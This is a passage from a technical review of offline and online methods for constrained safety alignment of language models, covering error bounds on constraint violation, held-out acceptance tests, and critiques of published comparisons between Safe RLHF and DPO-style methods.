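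Random errors in the estimated costs have a similar effect. Suppose the true costs and the errors follow independent normal distributions under the reference policy, and neither is related to reward. Tilting the policy by the estimated cost then lowers the average true cost and the average error in proportion to their variances. If errors account for 20% of the variance in the estimated costs, 20% of the apparent improvement is error at any λ, and an estimated margin of 5.39 corresponds to a true margin of 4.3.

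Labeling the trained model's own responses would reveal both problems. Safe RLHF collected such labels in every round, while the offline methods normally keep their original cost model.

### Theorems on constraint violation

Three theorems bound how far a policy can violate its constraint when the scores or the multiplier contain errors.

| Source | Policy covered | Bound on the violation | Main conditions |
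|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Exact optimum for the estimated scores | Score error times a factor that grows with distance from π_ref | Accurate score differences on reference responses |
| Wachi and colleagues | Exact optimum for the estimated scores and chosen λ | Data uncertainty times an exponential factor | Linear scores; estimated cost within the limit |
| PD-DPO | Random choice among K trained policies | Errors from too few rounds, labels and preference pairs | Known upper limit for λ*; bounded scores |

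Huang and colleagues measure the cost model's error by ε, the root-mean-square error in the cost difference between two reference-model responses to the same prompt. If π̂ is the exact optimum for the estimated scores, its true cost satisfies

E_π̂[c] ≤ E_π_ref[c] − b + ε·(√(1/2) + √(M/2)),

where b is the required margin and M is the average of (π̂/π_ref)² under the reference policy. M is 1 when the policies are identical and grows as π̂ concentrates on responses that were rare under π_ref.

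The short version of the theorem gives the violation as proportional to ε but omits the size of M. If scores for each prompt follow a normal distribution, √M is the exponential of the KL divergence. At a divergence of 4.5, the bound on the violation is about 64ε, so a typical error of 0.1 could lead to a violation of 6.4. In the example with A₂, the bound is 1.27 and the actual violation is 0.22. The bound is loose, but it correctly reflects that distance from the reference policy is a source of risk.

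Wachi and colleagues assume that reward and cost are both linear functions of the same features. For each response, U_r and U_c measure how poorly the reward data and the cost data cover its features. If the estimated cost of π̂ is within the limit, they bound the true violation by

α·E_π*[U_c·exp(2Γ/β)], with Γ = α(U_r + λ*U_c) + |λ* − λ̂|·B.

Here π* is the true optimum, λ̂ is the multiplier the developer used, α converts poor coverage into a bound on the score error, and B limits the size of the scores.

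The exponential can be very large. With β = 0.1 and B = 1, an error of 0.3 in λ multiplies the bound by e⁶, or about 400. This factor appears because the proof converts an average over the trained policy into an average over π*, which nobody can sample. Before this conversion, the bound is α·E_π̂[U_c]. A developer who can sample the trained model and calculate U_c can use this earlier bound and avoid the exponential.

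The companion theorem's bound on the objective does not shrink to zero, even with unlimited data and the exact multiplier. At a cost limit of zero, it still allows a loss of λ*·B. In the three-response example, that is at least 0.646, while the untrained reference policy is only 0.054 below the optimum. The bound therefore cannot be used to distinguish a perfectly trained model from an untrained one.

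The PD-DPO theorem in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* is the only one of the three that uses safety judgments on the trained policies' own responses. After each round, the algorithm samples N responses from the new policy and collects M₀ human safety labels for each. It converts each response's share of unsafe labels, p, into a cost, log(p/(1 − p)), and uses the average cost to update λ. The bound on the constraint violation includes sampling errors proportional to 1/√N and 1/√M₀, as well as terms for the number of rounds and the coverage of the preference data.

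This estimate would be hard to obtain in practice. A response with a cost of −3 has about a 5% chance of being labeled unsafe each time. With ten labels, there is a 62% chance that all are "safe", in which case the formula gives a cost of minus infinity. A developer would have to cap such values or collect many more labels. The PD-DPO experiments do not use this estimate, so the theorem's guarantee does not apply to the models tested.

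*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* criticizes both of the other results. It objects that Huang and colleagues assume the true optimum π* satisfies the constraint under the estimated costs, which is hard to verify. The objection is serious because π* usually lies exactly on the limit, so any error that raises its estimated cost, however small, breaks the assumption. However, their proof uses the assumption only for the objective, and the bound on constraint violation holds without it.

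The bounds of Wachi and colleagues depend on the gap between λ* and λ̂, and their method has no procedure for finding λ*. They have been criticized on the grounds that this gap could be arbitrarily large, but they assume that λ̂ lies in the same bounded interval as λ*, which limits it. The bounds can still be too loose to be useful because the gap is inside an exponential. The PD-DPO algorithm avoids this term by updating λ.

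### Held-out tests with a stated failure probability

Developers can get a more useful guarantee by testing the final model directly. A standard way to provide the kind of high-confidence guarantee that HC-RLHF asks for is a test on held-out data:

1. Set aside prompts that represent the intended use, and do not use them for training, choosing λ or choosing between models.
2. Generate a response to each prompt from the final model, using the deployment settings.
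3. Score the responses and calculate an upper confidence limit for the average cost.
4. Accept the model only if this upper limit is at or below d.

With a 95% confidence limit, a model whose true average cost is above d has at most a 5% chance of passing. The share of accepted models that violate the constraint can still be much higher than 5%. Suppose a developer tests 90 models with true average costs just above d and 10 with costs well below it. If about 5% of the models above d and 80% of those below it pass, 4.5 of the 12.5 accepted models, or 36%, violate the constraint.

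The test works just as well for models trained offline. It evaluates the model's responses, so it does not depend on the loss, the multiplier or the training algorithm. The developer only has to generate new responses for the test, and the model never trains on them.

The developer has to train for a stricter limit than the one in the test, because a model exactly at the limit passes only 5% of the time. With the larger standard error for C-DPO, 0.37, the true average cost must be about −1.1 for a 90% chance of passing a test at zero. This uncertainty makes the model less helpful than the constraint permits, though a larger test reduces the loss.

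Repeated testing weakens the guarantee. C-DPO, for example, chooses among the models from 15 rounds partly by their estimated cost. If 15 models were exactly at the limit and each had an independent 5% chance of passing, at least one would pass with 54% probability. A developer can choose a candidate on one set of prompts and test it once on another. If it fails, the next candidate needs new prompts or a share of the original 5% chance of passing a model at the limit.

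The normal approximation behind the 1.645 standard errors can also fail when a few responses have extreme costs. Hoeffding's inequality gives a limit that holds for any distribution with a known range. For 2,000 independent responses with costs between −40 and 40, the measured average must be below −2.19 to pass a test at zero using Hoeffding's inequality, compared with −0.61 using the normal approximation with a standard deviation of 16.70.

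Testing the share of unsafe responses avoids some of these difficulties because human labels measure it directly, without a cost scale. If annotators find no unsafe responses among n independent ones, the upper 95% confidence limit for the unsafe share is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For the 83 red-teaming prompts that Wachi and colleagues used, finding no unsafe responses would give a limit of 3.5%. Showing that the share is below 1% requires 299 responses with none unsafe, and showing that it is below 0.1% requires 2,995. For SafeDPO, 25 of 798 answers were rated unsafe, which gives an upper limit of about 4.3% if the cost model's ratings are correct.

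Human labels on thousands of responses are expensive, so a developer can combine a small number of them with a cost model. The cost model classifies a large sample of the trained model's responses, and annotators then label a random part of that sample. The correction is the share of the labeled part that annotators call unsafe minus the share that the cost model calls unsafe. It is added to the cost model's unsafe share for the whole sample. For example, if the cost model calls 3% of all responses unsafe, and annotators find 2 percentage points more than the cost model does on the labeled part, the corrected estimate is 5%. The confidence limit must include the uncertainty in the correction, which is usually most of the total uncertainty when few responses have human labels. This procedure accounts for cost-model errors that appeared during training, but not for harm that the annotators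 also miss.

### Reweighting stored responses is a poor substitute

MoCAN calculates λ by reweighting scored responses from π_ref, without generating new ones. These weights cannot show whether the trained model meets the constraint, because they describe the ideal policy π_λ, which training may not have reached. For the network that could not distinguish A from B, the calculation gives a cost of zero at λ*, but the trained network has a cost of 0.126.

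The correct weight for testing a trained network π_θ is π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). Both models can compute these probabilities exactly, but the ratios vary widely for long responses. If two responses have 200 tokens each and their average log-ratios differ by 0.05 per token, one gets about 22,000 times the weight of the other. A few responses then determine the result, as they do when a developer estimates λ with a small β.

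Reweighting also misses new behavior. Suppose the trained model gives an unsafe response D, with cost 1, 20% of the time, while π_ref gives it once in 100,000. The other 80% of the trained model's responses have an average cost of −0.2, so the true expected cost is 0.04, slightly above a limit of zero. A file of 128 stored responses to this prompt almost certainly does not contain D, so after the weights are scaled to sum to one, the estimated cost is about −0.2 and the model appears to pass.

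Before scaling, the weights should average 1. In this example they would average about 0.8, so the developer could notice that some of the trained model's probability lies outside the stored responses. With real language models, the weights usually vary too much to distinguish an average of 0.8 from 1. But generating 100 new responses from the trained model would produce about 20 copies of D.

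## Comparisons with online Safe RLHF

In theory, online and offline training lead to the same model. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* proves that, for a fixed λ, PD-DPO's offline loss has the same optimal solutions as fitting a reward model and a cost model and then maximizing the Lagrangian, as Safe RLHF does. If one method does better in an experiment, the reason must be the data, the multiplier, the starting model, or training that stops short of the optimum. Published comparisons usually change several of these at once.

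Safe RLHF is a strong baseline, since it far outperformed Alpaca-7B in the BeaverTails experiments. Beaver v2 and v3 also benefited from new human labels in each round, so a comparison between an offline method and v3 reflects three rounds of data collection as well as a different training algorithm.

The table summarizes the main comparisons. SACPO (stepwise alignment for constrained policy optimization) is the two-step method of Wachi and colleagues, which trains a model for helpfulness and then retrains it for safety.

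| Offline method | Online model | Judge | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-DPO | Beaver-v1 | Beaver reward and cost models | C-DPO has a higher reward, Beaver-v1 a lower cost |
| SACPO | Beaver v1, v2 and v3 | GPT-4 | SACPO leads on helpfulness and safety |
| MoCAN | Beaver-v1 | GPT-4 | MoCAN is safer at a given level of helpfulness |
| SafeDPO | Safe RLHF | Beaver cost model | 97% of answers safe for SafeDPO, 89% for Safe RLHF |
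| PD-DPO | Beaver-v3 | Beaver reward and cost models, GPT-4 | Beaver-v3 leads on PKU-SafeRLHF, PD-DPO on TruthfulQA |

In every row except the last, the researchers concluded that their own method was better. The PD-DPO result on PKU-SafeRLHF is more credible than most because it is unfavorable to the method the paper proposes.

### C-DPO reaches a higher reward at a higher cost

Liu and colleagues scored 10,000 answers from each model and concluded that C-DPO achieves significantly higher rewards than Safe RLHF under the same safety constraint. All the models in the next table meet the cost limit of zero, but their average costs differ widely, and a model can usually achieve a higher reward if its cost is allowed to rise.

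One way to correct for this is to mix Beaver-v1 with the DPO baseline from the same experiment, which has a reward of 6.16 and a cost of 12.45. Answering 9% of prompts with the DPO model and the rest with Beaver-v1 gives the same average cost as C-DPO at λ = 1. Answering 46% with the DPO model gives the same average cost as C-DPO at λ = 0.4.

| Model | Average cost | Average reward | Reward of the mixture at the same cost |
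|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver-v1 | −11.64 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| C-DPO, λ = 1 | −9.47 | 2.90 | 0.91 |
| C-DPO, λ = 0.4 | −0.58 | 4.26 | 3.04 |

The difference in cost explains about two thirds of the gap between Beaver-v1 and the λ = 0.4 model. C-DPO keeps an advantage of 1.22 at λ = 0.4 and 1.99 at λ = 1. Sampling error is too small to explain these advantages, since the standard error of each average reward is at most about 0.13.

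However, the starting models could explain this. Beaver-v1 started from Alpaca-7B, while C-DPO started from a fine-tuned Llama-2-7B. Before any preference training, that Llama model had an average reward of 1.78, compared with 0.39 for Beaver-v1. The table has no score for Alpaca-7B, so we cannot compare how much each method improved its starting model. Fine-tuning on BeaverTails may also have taught the Llama model to write in the style of the responses used to train the reward model.

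The judges also supplied C-DPO's training labels, but Liu and colleagues point out that Safe RLHF used the same models. Both methods therefore had a chance to exploit the judges' mistakes, which makes the choice of judge less of a problem for this comparison.

Beaver-v1's very low cost may itself be a failure of the online method. Dai and colleagues trained it with a limit of zero, which the exact optimum would normally just meet. A cost of −11.64 suggests that training gave up reward for safety that the limit did not require. (The test prompts may also have been easier to answer safely than the training prompts.)

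The sample answers do not match the ranking by cost. When asked how to smuggle goods across a border, Beaver-v1 suggested paying a smuggler in cash under a false name. When asked why men are better suited to leadership, it cited their larger brains. C-DPO at λ = 1 avoided both answers, although its average cost is higher. A few selected examples cannot show how often this happens, but they suggest that small differences in Beaver cost may not reflect differences in actual harm.

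### GPT-4 comparisons favor SACPO and MoCAN

SACPO first trains a helpfulness model π_H with DPO. It then trains on safety comparisons, with π_H as the new reference policy and β/λ as the new KL weight. A variant called P-SACPO uses a large λ in the second step, which produces an overly cautious model, and then averages that model's weights with those of π_H. Developers can change the proportions of this average without retraining.

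Wachi and colleagues started from the same Alpaca-7B model as Safe RLHF and used GPT-4 to compare each trained model's answers with Alpaca's. Several of their SACPO models had higher win rates than Safe RLHF's Beaver models on both helpfulness and safety. Better data do not explain this result, because Wachi and colleagues say their data conditions were the same as Beaver-v1's and less favorable than those of v2 and v3.

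The prompts probably matter more. Dai and colleagues used red-teaming prompts to measure both helpfulness and harm. Wachi and colleagues kept 83 of these for safety but measured helpfulness on 129 harmless requests from AlpacaEval, a benchmark of ordinary instructions. They made the change because, in early experiments, GPT-4 rated Beaver-v2 and a DPO model trained only for safety as more helpful than the researchers thought they were.

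The PD-DPO experiments show the same effect, with GPT-4's helpfulness and harmlessness ratings on PKU-SafeRLHF rising together. When every prompt invites a harmful answer, a safe model can score well on both measures with the same refusal. Harmless requests are a better test of everyday helpfulness. Still, Wachi and colleagues changed the test after seeing a competing model do well on the old one, so it would be useful to see results from both.

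SACPO also had more chances to score well, because Wachi and colleagues tested it with a wide range of β/λ and several combinations of training losses, while each Beaver model is a single point on their plots. The results were much worse when the safety step used KTO, a loss for single responses marked good or bad, than when it used DPO. When researchers choose the best of many models by their test scores, some of the apparent lead is luck. A win rate near 50% has a standard error of 4.4 percentage points with 129 prompts and 5.5 with 83.

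Huang and colleagues ran the comparison that comes closest to isolating the effect of the training method. MoCAN and Beaver-v1 share a starting model, and MoCAN used the released Beaver-v1 reward and cost models. GPT-4 judged the responses to the same kinds of prompts, and MoCAN was the safest method tested at any given level of helpfulness. The experiment again compares a curve for MoCAN with a single point for Beaver-v1. Safe RLHF could also produce a curve if trained with several cost limits, and Beaver-v1 may not be its best model at that level of helpfulness.

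A model can have a high win rate against Alpaca and still give many unsafe answers, so this result is compatible with the low share of safe answers that Kim and colleagues found when they reran MoCAN. Their result is more relevant to a developer who needs a low rate of unsafe answers.

### SafeDPO's ranking changes between experiments

SafeDPO gave more safe answers than Safe RLHF in the experiments by Kim and colleagues, but it did worse than Beaver-v3 on the PKU-SafeRLHF test set in the PD-DPO experiments. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* attributes SafeDPO's limited performance to inefficient learning about cost.

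The training setup could also explain the result. The PD-DPO paper retrained SafeDPO directly from Alpaca-7B, without the extra supervised fine-tuning that Kim and colleagues used, so that all methods would have the same starting point. This is reasonable, but the paper kept SafeDPO's other settings, including a learning rate of 0.000001, thirty times lower than PD-DPO's. A rate that works after extra fine-tuning may be too low without it.

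The two experiments also use different metrics, with Kim and colleagues reporting the share of safe answers and the PD-DPO comparison using average costs and GPT-4 ratings. SafeDPO's objective doesn't favor safer answers among those that are already safe, so average cost is a less natural test of it.

The evidence for BSO is more indirect. BSO outperforms SafeDPO, but SafeDPO's ranking against Safe RLHF depends on the setup, so this lead does not show that BSO would beat Safe RLHF. The BSO experiments use newer but smaller models than Alpaca-7B. The Beaver comparisons all use 7B models from the 2023 Llama generation, and Wachi and colleagues acknowledge that SACPO may not work as well on much larger models.

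### Beaver-v3 beats PD-DPO on safety prompts

The PD-DPO experiments ran the same tests on several released and retrained models. On PKU-SafeRLHF, Beaver-v3 had the best results under both the Beaver-v1 scoring models and GPT-4. This agreement matters because Beaver's own scoring models might be biased toward a Beaver policy, while GPT-4 has no connection to Beaver.

The PD-DPO models scored higher on TruthfulQA. The Beaver models again scored the answers for helpfulness and harm, not truthfulness, so the result is some evidence of how well the tested models handle unfamiliar prompts, provided that the scoring models can handle them too.

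*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* treats Beaver-v3's lead as part of a general trade-off in which reinforcement learning gives better results than DPO but needs more memory. It cites *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* by Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), who studied the question for ordinary preference training. Online training may plausibly have an advantage because the cost model can penalize a new kind of harmful answer as soon as PPO starts to produce it, while DPO learns only from responses already in its dataset. The MODPO experiments fit this pattern less well, because offline training did at least as well overall as reinforcement learning.

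Beaver-v3 also had more data, which may explain its lead even if PPO and DPO work equally well. In separate experiments, PD-DPO at λ = 3 had an average reward of 0.14 and an average cost of −10.60, while Liu and colleagues measured 0.39 and −11.64 for Beaver-v1, apparently with the same scoring models but on different prompts. If these figures are roughly comparable, one round of Safe RLHF is about as good as PD-DPO, and most of v3's lead comes from the later rounds. Training a DPO model on the data from all three rounds would test whether the extra data explains that lead.

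### The same loss can give different results

The comparison between PD-DPO and SACPO shows how much the training details matter. Let y₊ be the more harmful response in a pair and y₋ the safer one. The PD-DPO loss uses the difference between two log-ratio scores, that of the helpfulness model, s_H, and that of the policy, s. Both scores contain the same reference probability, which cancels:

s_H − s = β·log(π_H/π_ref) − β·log(π/π_ref) = −β·log(π/π_H).

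Substituting this into the loss gives

−E[log σ((β/λ)·(log(π(y₋|x)/π_H(y₋|x)) − log(π(y₊|x)/π_H(y₊|x))))].

This is the DPO loss on safety comparisons, with π_H as the reference policy and β/λ as the KL weight. Minimizing it is the second step of SACPO.

The released SACPO model in the comparison has β = 0.1 and β/λ = 0.025, so its λ is 4. The researchers also trained PD-DPO with β = 0.1 and λ = 4, and it did better than SACPO on PKU-SafeRLHF. The two losses are identical, so the difference must have another cause. PD-DPO starts this step from the original reference model, while SACPO starts from the helpfulness model. PD-DPO used a learning rate of 0.00003 and processed 8 pairs per GPU per update, compared with 0.00002 and 32 pairs for SACPO. The helpfulness models also came from separate training runs.

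Small leads in the other comparisons could have similar causes. Researchers usually tune their own method and use a competitor's published model or settings. For example, the PD-DPO comparison includes four fixed values of λ for PD-DPO but only one setting each for SACPO and PeCAN.

### What each method needs

| Method | Models to train | Scoring models | New responses | How λ is found | Compute |
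|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Reward model, cost model and policy | Reward and cost | At every training step | Updated during training | Eight 80 GB A800 GPUs |
| C-DPO | One policy per round | Reward and cost | 4,000 after each round | Updated after each round | One 40 GB A100 |
| MoCAN | One policy | Reward and cost | 128,000 before training | Minimizing D(λ) | About 15 hours on one A6000 |
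| PeCAN | Three policies | None | From π_ref, before the final run | Minimizing D(λ) | About 15 hours per run on one A6000 |
| SACPO | Two policies | None | None | Trying several values | Two DPO-style runs |
| PD-DPO, fixed λ | Two policies | None | None | Trying several values | One 96 GB GH200 |
| PD-DPO, adaptive λ | Two policies, then 20 more steps | Cost | During the extra steps | Updated during the extra steps | Four GH200s for the extra steps, under an hour |
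| SafeDPO and BSO | One policy | None | None | No λ | One DPO-style run |

The row for Safe RLHF leaves out the value estimates that PPO trains alongside the policy. The rows for MoCAN and C-DPO leave out the training of their scoring models, because both used models that were already released.

*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* counts the required models differently, with two each for PD-DPO and SACPO, one for SafeDPO, and three each for Safe RLHF, C-DPO, MoCAN and PeCAN. This count is fair if a developer starts with only preference data and already knows the right λ. In practice, Huang and colleagues trained only one policy for each MoCAN result, while C-DPO's settings allow for 15. Trying four values of λ with PD-DPO takes five policies, because the four runs can share one helpfulness model.

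Offline methods need less hardware at any one time. The PD-DPO paper reports that PD-DPO with a fixed λ fits on one GH200, but that Beaver-v3's training could not be run on one. Liu and colleagues claim that C-DPO needs even less, a single 40 GB GPU. But C-DPO uses LoRA, which developers can also use with PPO, so some of its reduction in hardware does not come from training offline.

Total computing time depends on how many offline runs a developer needs. The MODPO experiments timed both approaches on the same task, and one reinforcement learning run took about as long as three and a half MODPO runs. If this ratio holds for other methods, SACPO's two runs take less time than one online run, PeCAN's three take slightly less, and C-DPO's 15 rounds take more than four times as long. Choosing λ by trial and error can also cancel out the time saved.

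Human labels are another large expense, which hardware figures don't include. Safe RLHF collected new labels in every round. The offline experiments are cheap to run because they mostly reuse public labels and scoring models from the same research group. A developer with a new definition of harm would have to collect labels for either approach.

PD-DPO may need few helpfulness labels. When the researchers trained its helpfulness model on 1% of the data (about 270 pairs), the final model's average reward at λ = 3 fell only from 0.14 to −0.69, and its average cost improved from −10.60 to −12.12. The harm comparisons evidently account for most of the result on these prompts.

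### Is offline training steadier?

Papers on offline methods often describe Safe RLHF as unstable. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work for this claim, as do Huang and colleagues, who add that methods of this type are sensitive to their settings. Wachi and colleagues call Safe RLHF more complex and unstable than ordinary RLHF. Li and colleagues observed instability in online training, but only at deliberately large step sizes. None of this evidence shows a Safe RLHF run failing at the method's usual settings.

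To show that offline training is steadier, researchers would have to train both kinds of model several times with different random seeds and compare the spread of the results. Liu and colleagues used seed 42 throughout and compared their models with a single released Beaver-v1. The PD-DPO tables give one reward and one cost for each setting, with no measure of variation between runs. Dai and colleagues completed three rounds of online training, which shows that the method can work but is weak evidence of how often it fails.

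In theory, SACPO's offline training produces the same model whether helpfulness or safety comes first. Wachi and colleagues found broadly similar results for the two orders, except at β/λ = 0.01, where training for safety first gave noticeably different results. They suspect that the network could not represent the ideal policy or that DPO did not reach its optimum.

The version of PD-DPO that adjusts λ during training shows the clearest signs of instability. The table lists its results on PKU-SafeRLHF for four cost limits.

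| Cost limit | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | −12.34 | −2.47 |
| 1.495 | −9.96 | 3.05 |
| 1.5 | −4.26 | 4.54 |
| 1.6 | 1.66 | 5.63 |

Raising the limit from 1.495 to 1.5 increases the average reward by 5.7. Such a small change should have almost no effect on the optimum, so most of this difference probably comes from variation between runs or a training process that is extremely sensitive to its settings. Three of the four models also exceed their limits, by 1.6 to 4.0 points.

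These results are hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that adjusting λ greatly improves the model. The researchers chose the limit of 1.495 for their main experiments, but in this table the model with that limit has a much lower reward and a much higher cost than PD-DPO with λ fixed at 3. The table may contain an error. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the reported gain from adjusting λ should carry little weight.

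If the table is correct, updating the multiplier λ during training seems to cause more trouble than reinforcement learning does. This version of PD-DPO still trains with a DPO-style loss, but it updates λ while the policy is changing, as Safe RLHF does. Its step size for λ was 0.5, compared with 0.04 for Beaver-v3, and λ had only 20 steps to settle. With λ fixed at 3, the results changed gradually even with 99% of the helpfulness data removed.
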